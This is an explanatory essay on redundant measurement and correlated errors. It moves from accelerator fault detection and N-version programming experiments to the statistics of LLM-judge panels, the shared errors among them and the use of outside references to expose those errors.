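The shape of the λ curve depended on the fault. In quenches, the curve was bell-shaped. In one sudden electrical discharge, λ was ten times higher in the affected cavity than in any other, though the neighbouring cavities also passed the threshold. λ stayed below the threshold during a rapid change in detuning that had made the existing system shut down the power without a quench. Eichler and colleagues expected this, because a change in detuning affects both estimates equally and cancels out. This suited them because they didn't want detuning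 to trigger a shutdown, but engineers who wanted to detect it would need a different residual.

The threshold alone would not have prevented every needless shutdown. Deliberately changing the cavity's coupling to its power supply also raised λ above 10.8, so the system would also have to recognise the shape of the curve. Eichler and colleagues leave automatic recognition to future work. They analysed the faults after the event, though they had run the method live on a few cavities.

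### When several readings share a source

Adding readings helps less when they depend on the same component. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (Ratasich, Platzer and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle in five ways, using its existing sensors instead of costly duplicates. Three of the five estimates rely on the same laser rangefinder. If the rangefinder fails, those three can be wrong together and outvote the two that don't use it. Ratasich and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates from diverse sources.

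Identical computer programs are the extreme case of this problem. Three copies of a program contain the same bugs, so a vote among them can't correct for those bugs. N-version programming is an attempt to make software redundancy useful by having N people or teams write separate programs from one specification. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and says its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical engineering. Now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, people have begun to experiment with it again.

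The appeal of running several versions of a program depends on how often they fail together. If three versions fail independently, each on a fraction p of inputs, at least two fail together on about 3p² of inputs, so a failure rate of one in a thousand would fall to about three in a million. Some advocates proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many cases and accepting any output on which they agreed, but this would miss every mistake the two versions shared.

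### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran the tests in 1984 and published the full paper in 1986. Engineers already relied on paired programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. In Gothenburg, railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed.

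Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results it produced for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

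The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, with as many as eight programs failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a group of three on about 40, which made the group about 17 times as reliable. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on at most 1.5 inputs per million, making it several hundred times as reliable as a single version.

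Knight and Leveson suspected that people working alone make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When a questionnaire asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, their answers were surprisingly similar. Later analysis complicated this explanation by showing that programs often failed on the same input because of bugs that had little in common, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Looking only for identical bugs would therefore have underestimated how often the programs failed together.

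### The dispute over independence

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson got this result because they had used a casual programming process, tested too little and not followed the strict rules that keep teams apart. They also pointed to their own six-version experiment, which had only one pair of identical faults among the 82 that the teams removed before acceptance.

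Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were at least as reliable as those in UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though one comparison might be unfair because the test cases may have been deliberately difficult. They also objected that counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail on the same input. As far as they could find, no one had tested independence in the six-version experiment.

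The critics had a better point about the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group as having failed whenever most of its versions failed at once, even if their wrong outputs differed. That is a failure for a system that must keep working, but someone who only wants to detect faults would notice the disagreement. The 40 failures per million may therefore overstate how many would have gone unnoticed. The definition makes no difference to the launch decision, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same.

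In a later replication, four universities working with NASA produced 20 versions and ran them on 921,000 inputs, and the versions again did not fail independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The dependence seems to have been weaker in this experiment. According to the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply, the average failure rate was about 6,000 per million for one version and 200 per million for three. The rate for three was roughly twice the highest rate possible under independence, compared with at least 27 times in the earlier experiment.

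How often programs fail together can therefore vary widely from one set of programs to another, so engineers cannot take the rate from an earlier study. Measuring it becomes impractical when the programs have to be extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If they fail independently, they will fail together once in ten billion runs. If shared mistakes make joint failures a thousand times more common, they will still happen only once in ten million runs, and a test of a million runs will most likely show none in either case.

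## Can disagreement between evaluators reveal an error they share?

LLM judges on a panel grading the same answer are all estimating its true quality. Subtracting the panel's average from each score leaves only the disagreement among the judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, observe that people often take consensus among judges as strong evidence that a verdict is right. Whether it is depends on what kind of errors the judges make.

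### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab write the scores that J judges give to answer a to prompt x as

r(x,a) = q(x,a)·1 + b(x) + e(x,a)

Here r is the list of J scores on a common scale, and 1 is a list of J ones, so the true quality q contributes equally to every score. b(x) lists each judge's offset for the prompt, which stays the same across all answers to that prompt. e(x,a) lists the errors that vary from answer to answer.

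If the scores are the coordinates of a point in J-dimensional space, a change in quality moves the point along the all-ones direction, in which every score rises or falls by the same amount. The panel's mean score depends only on how far along this direction the point lies. Disagreement depends only on how far the point lies to the side, at right angles to it:

D = (1/J) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)²

where r̄ is the mean score. These are the thermometer residuals again, squared and averaged.

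Suppose each judge's error is eⱼ = c + uⱼ, where the shared part c and the individual parts uⱼ are all independent, and every uⱼ has the same variance. If the judges also have the same offset for each prompt, then

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

E[D] = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where ē is the average of the judges' errors and E[D] is the expected disagreement. The shared part c affects the error of the mean but not the disagreement. The table applies the formulas to three panels of four judges.

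| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared error | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Large shared error | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Small shared error, noisier judges | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.90 |

If the first panel became like the second, the typical error of its mean score would rise from about 0.33 to 0.77 points, but its judges would disagree no more than before. The third panel disagrees three times as much as the second, yet its mean score has only about half the error variance. A team that picked whichever of those two panels agreed more would pick the less accurate one.

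When the shared error grows, each judge's scores do spread out more, and the covariance between any two judges' scores rises by 0.49. But exactly the same changes would occur if the judges were as good as before and the answers varied more in quality.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity is general. Take any function h(x,a) that averages zero over the answers to a prompt. Now suppose that the true quality is q + h instead of q, and that each judge's error is eⱼ − h instead of eⱼ. Judge j's score is then

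(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ = rⱼ

Every judge gives every answer the same score as before, so the disagreement, the correlations and any other statistic calculated from the scores also stay the same. But the panel's average error has changed by h. No method that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

For example, suppose half the answers are long and half are short, and four judges all score the long ones two points higher. The long answers may be no better, with every judge overrating them by a point and underrating the short ones by a point. Or the long answers may really be two points better. Collecting more scores from these judges would not show which is true, however many were collected, and neither would adding a fifth judge that scores the same way.

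The three thermometers that all read 4 degrees high had the same problem, but with judges the undetectable error can vary from case to case in any way, however nonlinear. Replacing the linear parity check with a more sophisticated formula therefore doesn't help.

The proof does not rule out progress under further assumptions. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats scores as the result of true quality and several confounders, which are hidden influences, such as a preference for long answers, that affect many judges at once. It assumes that few judges influence one another directly and, for continuous scores, that each hidden factor affects the judges in a distinct pattern. The method can then separate the factors, but it still needs a rule for identifying which one is quality. The default is the factor that causes the strongest shared variation.

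Across 12 public benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues report up to 26.8% less error than existing ways of combining judges' scores, so the assumptions can be good enough to be useful. They are least reliable when the judges share a large error. If length affected all the judges' scores more than quality did, the default rule would treat length as quality. Where the rule is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers to pick the right factor.

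### Where judges differ from sensors

Disagreement can still expose errors that only some judges make, but even this works only when the judges meet the conditions a parity check relies on, which they often don't.

Quality cancels out of the difference between judges' scores only if it affects every judge's score equally. Judges may use the same scale differently, so one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Afrin and Shihab caution that ranking the answers can't replace putting the scores on a common scale, because ranks don't show how far apart two answers are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, measured how serious the mismatch can be. Six LLM judges from different providers scored 499 answers to maths and science questions whose correctness was known. For each unit of quality, one judge's score rose by 0.87 and another's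 by only 0.32. If the evaluated system improved, the difference between those two scores would therefore shift by more than half the improvement, even if neither judge had changed.

Standardising each judge's scores to the same average and spread doesn't fully solve this, because part of the spread comes from the judge's errors. Sunkavalli used the known answers to equalise the judges' responses to quality, and notes that this is possible only in a test, because in practice the team doesn't yet know the quality. Some judges also have curved scales. If a judge gives 10 to everything above a moderate standard, shifting and rescaling its scores can't make them match those of a judge that still distinguishes good answers from excellent ones.

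A correction that works on average can also fail on particular prompts. Suppose the four judges in the first panel have offsets of +1, 0, 0 and −1 on questions about tax law. The offsets cancel in the panel's mean, but they raise expected disagreement from 0.30 to 0.80. A detector based on disagreement would raise an alarm whenever more customers asked about tax. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids the problem, because each judge's offset cancels in the difference between its two scores.

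A judge's normal noise level is also harder to establish than a thermometer's. A judge may be consistent on arithmetic but erratic on poetry, so a threshold that works for one mix of cases can cause constant false alarms or miss real faults on another.

When four judges score the same item, one score is enough to estimate its quality, and the other three provide checks for consistency. An error shared by all four enters each score exactly as quality does, so the checks cancel both and cannot reveal the error. Adding judges only adds more checks of the same kind.

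Majority voting works only when most judges are right. But a judge's errors depend on the case, so one misleading answer can make every judge wrong at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

The remaining difference is that a physical law connects an aircraft's speed and acceleration, but no equation specifies how judges' helpfulness and accuracy scores should relate. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer et al., 2025) makes the broader point that control engineering works with explicit mathematical descriptions of a system, while an AI model's behaviour is implicit in what it has learned from data, so it is difficult to transfer safety analysis directly from one to the other.

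### Outside information that makes a shared error visible

A shared error becomes detectable once something other than the judges provides information about q. For some tasks, a program can provide it by checking a maths answer against an answer key or running code against tests. For others, people can label a sample of cases. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes that the judges share. Factual claims can also be checked against evidence. Panels that judge factual accuracy without reference material can all miss the same false claim, so *JuryProbe* (2026) identifies the panel's riskiest decisions to accept a claim and sends them to a verifier that has evidence.

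A team that knows what to look for can detect a shared error with a modest number of trusted labels. Suppose the panel's mean score for a long answer has a random error of about 0.77 points, as in the second row of the table, plus a constant error of half a point. The team could estimate the constant error to within about 0.15 points from accurate labels for 100 long answers. If it averaged the error over all answers, and the judges underrated short answers as much as they overrated long ones, the two errors would cancel and the panel would appear unbiased. Outside labels therefore help most when the team compares different kinds of answers.

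*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) shows the value of outside information with real data, though its models were simulating survey respondents rather than acting as judges. Six language models estimated what share of people in each of 12 countries would choose each answer to 60 questions. Errors common to all six models accounted for 58% of the variance in their errors. For each question, Zerhoudi measured how far the models' average was from the human results in seven of the countries, then subtracted this amount from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 0.194 to 0.129. Disagreement between the models did not change, because the correction moved all six models' estimates equally. Using corrections from unrelated questions instead raised the error to 0.246.

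Disagreement was a better sign of error in estimates of the difference between two countries than in estimates for a single country. Zerhoudi classed an estimate as unacceptable if it was off by more than ten percentage points. An unacceptable estimate came with more disagreement than an acceptable one 87% of the time for differences between two countries and 71% of the time for single countries. Much of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled when two countries were compared. By the same logic, disagreement among judges may be a better sign of error in the estimated gap between two chatbots than in either chatbot's score, if the judges' shared error affects both chatbots equally.

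Even for comparisons, low disagreement did not guarantee an acceptable result. Zerhoudi examined what would happen if humans assessed the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement. Of the remaining comparisons with enough data to decide, 54.8% were still unacceptable, down from 63.7% before the top 20% were removed.

### Why one noisy reference looks like a shared error

An outside reference often contains its own errors. If these average zero, they have little effect on an estimate of a constant bias, because they cancel over many cases. They are a much bigger problem for estimating the size of the panel's case-by-case errors.

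Suppose the reference reads q + η, where η is its error. Subtracting this reading and the offset from judge j's score gives an apparent error of

(q + eⱼ) − (q + η) = eⱼ − η

The reference's error, η, shifts every judge's apparent error by the same amount. If the reference rates an answer one point too high, all the judges appear to have rated it one point too low. Afrin and Shihab show that when η is independent of the judges' errors and has variance τ², it adds exactly τ² to the apparent error variance of the panel's mean. The judges' disagreement doesn't change, because η cancels when their scores are compared with one another.

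The true error variance of the mean is 0.11 for the table's first panel and 0.60 for the second. Measured against a reference with a noise variance of 0.49, the first panel's error variance would also appear to be 0.60. Someone who blamed the judges and replaced them with a perfect panel would still measure an error variance of 0.49.

Error in human labels can also make judges look more alike. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared 32 judges with the distribution of 100 human labels for each item. By one measure of diversity, the panel was worth 4.2 independent human labels on one of their datasets. With only five of the 100 labels as the reference, the same panel appeared to be worth 3.4. The judges' answers had not changed, so the drop came from error in the smaller human sample.

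### How two independent references remove the noise

The solution is to measure the panel's error against two references and multiply the results. If the references have errors η₁ and η₂, the product is

(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂) = ē² − ēη₁ − ēη₂ + η₁η₂

If the two references' errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, the last three terms average zero over many answers. That leaves the first term, whose average is the true error variance of the mean. With one reference, both factors contain the same η, so the product includes η², which can't average out because it is never negative.

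Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation with four judges and a true error variance of 0.625. As the noise variance of the references rose from 0 to 1, the estimate from a single reference rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the estimate from two references stayed between 0.621 and 0.623. The simulation generated independent errors, as the method assumes, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show that real references meet the method's conditions.

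### The test on real data

Afrin and Shihab also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. One reference was a check against the answer key, and the other was a reward model that wasn't on the panel. They used two answers to each of 80 problems so that the prompt-specific offsets would cancel. For each reference, they calculated the difference between the panel's apparent errors on the two answers, giving Δ₁ for one reference and Δ₂ for the other. Half the average of Δ₁Δ₂ estimates the error variance of the panel's combined score.

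Because 80 pairs might be unrepresentative, they wanted an upper limit that the true variance would stay below with a probability of at least 97.5%. This meant adding a correction of

C₁C₂ · √(log(1/0.025) / 2m)

where m is the number of pairs, and C₁ and C₂ are the largest sizes that Δ₁ and Δ₂ can have, both 2 in this test. The correction for 80 pairs is about 0.61. The median estimate was only 0.017, so the upper limit was about 37 times as large as the estimate and came almost entirely from the correction. Afrin and Shihab used these limits to bound how far the panel could overrate the answer it selected. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidate answers, the bound was no tighter than the one that already follows from the range of the scores.

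The correction shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Reducing it to the size of the median estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, each with readings from both references. The number is this large partly because the formula assumes Δ₁ and Δ₂ could vary over their full range, although they evidently varied much less. A formula that used their observed spread might need far fewer pairs.

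The answer key has no noise, so even a precise result would not have shown that a second reference removes noise from the first. With a perfect reference, a team can measure the panel's error directly. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that only their simulation supports the correction for noisy references.

The paper is a preprint from August 2026, and its experiments used small models. The reward models in the panels had up to about 7 billion parameters. The maths answers in this test came from a model with 360 million parameters that solved only 3% of the problems, so most pairs probably contained two wrong answers. The identification proof and the formulas hold for models of any size, but the measured variances may be very different for the large models that companies use as judges.

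### When the references share an error

Most tasks have no answer key, so both references may be models or people with errors in common. The two-reference estimate will be too high if the references share an error that the judges don't have, and too low if they share the judges' error. For example, if both references also contain all of the shared error c from the table's second panel, c cancels in ē − η₁ and ē − η₂, and the estimate falls from the correct 0.60 to 0.10. The panel with the large shared error then looks slightly better than the first panel, whose true value is 0.11.

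Choosing references from different model families doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Afrin and Shihab compared a Llama-based reward model with a Mistral-based one. The rank correlation between the two models' scores was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both models measured the same quality with independent noise, their scores should correlate positively, so the result for open-ended prompts is hard to reconcile with the method's assumptions. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

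Sunkavalli tries to estimate how much of the judges' error each reference shares, instead of assuming that it shares none. In this model, every judge's score is q + c + uⱼ, and reference k reads q + λₖc + vₖ, where λₖ is the fraction of the shared error that the reference contains and vₖ is its own noise. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges' average and each reference, and P the covariance between the references. Then

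Var(q) = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

and Var(c) = K − Var(q). The formula works because the shared error contributes less to the references than to the judges, while quality contributes equally to both. If either reference contains the whole of c, the denominator is zero and the formula gives no answer. Similar calculations have long existed in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

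In a simulation, Sunkavalli compared this method with the simpler practice of trusting one reference completely. Both references shared the judges' error, with correlations of 0.6 for the trusted reference and 0.5 for the other. The simpler practice estimated the other reference's correlation as −0.002, which would suggest that it was independent, while this method estimated 0.501.

Real judges haven't yet satisfied the model's assumptions. Sunkavalli provides a preliminary test of whether all the judges respond to quality and to the shared error in the same way. The two real panels, three people who rated 431 stories and the six LLM judges described earlier, both failed it. When applied to the LLM judges anyway, the method gave estimates of 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026 for artificial references whose actual correlations with the shared error were 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The first estimate would have led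 a team to reject a sound reference, and the last is impossible for a correlation.

Passing the test would not rule out every shared error. Sunkavalli points out that a bias equally present in all the judges and references would count as quality, and no statistic based on their covariances could distinguish the two. If the judges and references all use a coarse scale, such as one with five points, the same observed correlations can also arise whether a reference's error has a correlation of 0.30 or 0.80 with the judges' shared error. More references of the same kind don't resolve this ambiguity, because each adds its own unknown scale. Under the model's assumptions, at least three references with finely graded scores would resolve it.

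## How independent are the errors of real AI judges?

When every judge makes the same error, comparing their verdicts won't reveal it, but researchers can measure shared errors on test items with known answers. They have repeatedly found that language models from different companies fail on the same items and often give the same wrong answer. How much this weakens a panel of judges depends on how the failures cluster, which no single number can fully describe.

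### Measures of shared error

Suppose two judges each answer 100 questions with four options, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. On 8 of those 12, they choose the same wrong option. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 4 questions. The table applies five measures to this pair.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
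| Error correlation | (0.12 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) | 0.50 |
| Agreement when both err | 8 / 12 | 0.67 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.42 |
| Effective number of judges | 2 / (1 + 0.50) | 1.33 |
| All-wrong rate | 12 / 100 | 12% |

Error correlation is the ordinary correlation between two judges' records, with each wrong answer coded as 1 and each right answer as 0. It does not depend on which wrong option each judge chose. Agreement when both err is the share of questions both judges got wrong on which they chose the same wrong option, regardless of how often both were wrong. Judges that picked at random among the three wrong options would score 0.33 on this second measure.

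Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a chance-adjusted similarity:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models give the same answer, and c_exp is how often they would do so if they were independent but each kept its accuracy. In the example, independent judges would agree on the right option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 and on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, for a total of 0.653. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Where a model's probabilities for each option are available, the measure uses those instead of the final answer, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't count as disagreeing completely.

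The effective number of judges extends error correlation to a whole panel. If n judges have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent judges would have σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, no panel of any size is worth more than two independent judges.

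### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this formula to nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers. The correct label in the first three datasets is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose.

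The study also estimated how well the panel would do if its errors were independent. For each item, a simulation drew each judge's vote separately, using that judge's error pattern on items of similar difficulty, and took the majority vote. The last column gives the resulting accuracy.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote with independent errors |
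|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel fell about 8 to 22 percentage points short of what it would achieve if its members' errors were independent on the three language-inference datasets, and 6.8 points short on RewardBench. It performed clearly worse than its best member on three datasets and matched it on MNLI.

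Extra judges added little. On MNLI, an average group of five was worth 1.96 independent judges, and by the formula, an infinitely large panel with the same correlation would be worth about 2.6. Some judges lowered the panel's accuracy. Removing any one of six raised it, by as much as 1.3 points for Gemini, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seemed. The nine judges gave the same label to 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. A team that sends only disputed cases to people would therefore have accepted all 29 wrong labels without review.

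Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding some randomness to the answers barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

Part of the correlation might arise because some items are harder, as Knight and Leveson suspected of their programmers' shared mistakes. To test this, the study shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement between human annotators. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of the original correlation. The test can't rule out that some items are easy for people but hard for all language models, which would be a shared weakness.

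Some of the errors are debatable. On 22 of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half the annotators chose the "correct" label. The judges also shared a bias. In about half of the 51 cases, their main mistake was to label an item a contradiction when people saw none.

Of the tasks, only RewardBench resembles ordinary judging. The language-inference tasks have models classify sentences rather than grade another model's work, and none of the tasks involves scoring a long answer against a rubric. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figure of roughly two effective judges may not hold for newer models.

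### Why better aggregation recovers so little

A majority vote treats all judges alike, so a rule that accounts for their differences might recover some of the lost accuracy. *Nine Judges* weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items with known answers, which raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the judges' error rates without correct answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed 10.5% of the gap to independent voting.

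No stable method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A rule that gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did 2.5 points worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. The comparison did not include CARE, which explicitly models the hidden influences behind shared errors, but *Nine Judges* argues that CARE would face the same limit.

Items that every judge gets wrong account for only part of the loss. On MNLI, the majority was wrong on 280 items, but at least one judge was right on 229 of them. Nothing in the votes distinguished these correct answers from the mistakes judges make when they dissent from a correct majority.

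*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing with 15 models, some of them newer. The models answered questions themselves rather than judging other models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of 305 multiple-choice questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

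### Do errors converge as models improve?

Two large studies from 2025 found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) draws mainly on the answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, each to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

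Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most often when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face data, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement rate, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. After controlling for these factors, the rate was still higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

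Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their own measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that models copied from one another wouldn't distort the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that the rise isn't due merely to capable models making their remaining mistakes on hard questions.

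Faulty answer keys could produce some of this pattern. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such questions make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. Also, neither study followed models over time. Both compared stronger and weaker models from public leaderboards, so they are better evidence for a link between accuracy and similarity than for a forecast about future models.

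In the Colombian law test, Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option and found that strong models clustered together regardless of provider. This is weaker evidence of shared errors than it first appears, because accurate models agree largely by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement rises with accuracy even if errors don't converge.

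Shared mistakes distort evaluation when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues scored models using a judge's own answers as the answer key. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also tended to underrate more accurate models, because it rejected right answers that differed from its own. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own provider.

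Goel and colleagues also found the effect in open-ended grading. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all judges, scores rose with similarity even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Goel and colleagues note that proving similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. Even so, the correlation means that a team can't avoid favouritism merely by choosing a judge from a different company.

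### Why pairwise correlations understate joint failure

Correlation and the effective number are calculated from pairs of judges, but all the judges on a panel can fail together in ways that can't be seen in any pair. For example, suppose there are four equally common kinds of case and two panels of three judges.

| Kind of case | Wrong judges in panel A | Wrong judges in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
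| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 only |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 only |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 only |

In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. The pairwise error correlations are therefore zero, and the effective number of judges is three in both panels. But all three judges are never wrong together in panel A, while in panel B they are all wrong in a quarter of cases. A lower all-wrong rate doesn't guarantee a better majority vote, since a majority of panel A is wrong in three quarters of cases, compared with one quarter for panel B.

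Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this gap in pairwise information exists for any group of three or more, and gives a simple account of how it could arise in practice. Suppose that with probability π a question defeats every model, and that otherwise each model errs independently with probability a. The all-wrong rate for m models is then

β = π + (1 − π)aᵐ

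Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves π unchanged. If π is 5% and a is 20%, each model is wrong 24% of the time, and the correlation between any two models' errors is only 0.17. A panel of ten such models has an effective number of 4. Four independent models with the same error rate would all be wrong on 0.3% of questions, whereas all ten models in this panel are wrong on 5%.

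If the all-wrong rate is β, any rule that picks one of the models' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 − β, whether the rule is a vote or a program that chooses which model to trust.

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small open models. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, all the models got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2%. Chen then calculated the all-wrong rate that pairwise data would predict. The calculation gave each model a hypothetical score on each problem and counted its answer as wrong if the score fell below a threshold. The scores followed a joint normal distribution, with correlations fitted to how often each pair of models was wrong together. The predicted rate was 2.3%.

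The observed rate is about 2.5 times the 2.1% that a simplified version of the model predicts, with a 90% interval from 1.7 to 3.4 times. This prediction uses a correlation of 0.78, which is the average correlation the imaginary scores must have to reproduce the observed errors. An earlier version of Chen's analysis mistakenly used 0.53, the average raw correlation between the errors. That gave a predicted rate of 0.16%, which made the observed rate look 32 times the prediction.

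With only 17 failures, the 95% interval for the all-wrong rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. The discrepancy grew with the number of models, from none for pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Pairwise correlations may therefore give a reasonable estimate for a panel of three or five judges, but they are least reliable for the large panels that would seem safest.

### The effect of the answer format

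Whether every model failed together depended heavily on the kind of task.

| Task | Questions that every model missed | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| MATH-Hard (harder maths) | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science), multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| GPQA-Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The multiple-choice GPQA result conflicts with the others. At least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly, which puts the true rate of questions that every model gets wrong below about 3% with 95% confidence. Chen then removed the options from the same kind of question and asked for free responses. Average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and on 10 of 79 questions, every model was wrong. The 79 questions covered the same subject matter in both formats, so the format must have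 made the difference.

Guessing is a likely reason. If ten of the 52 models guess at random among four options, the chance that all ten miss is only 6%. One lucky guess keeps a question out of the all-wrong count, although it would not correct a majority vote. The free-response figure also has a weakness, because five LLM judges graded those answers. The judges agreed well with one another, but if they all rejected a correct answer, the question could be wrongly counted as one that every model failed.

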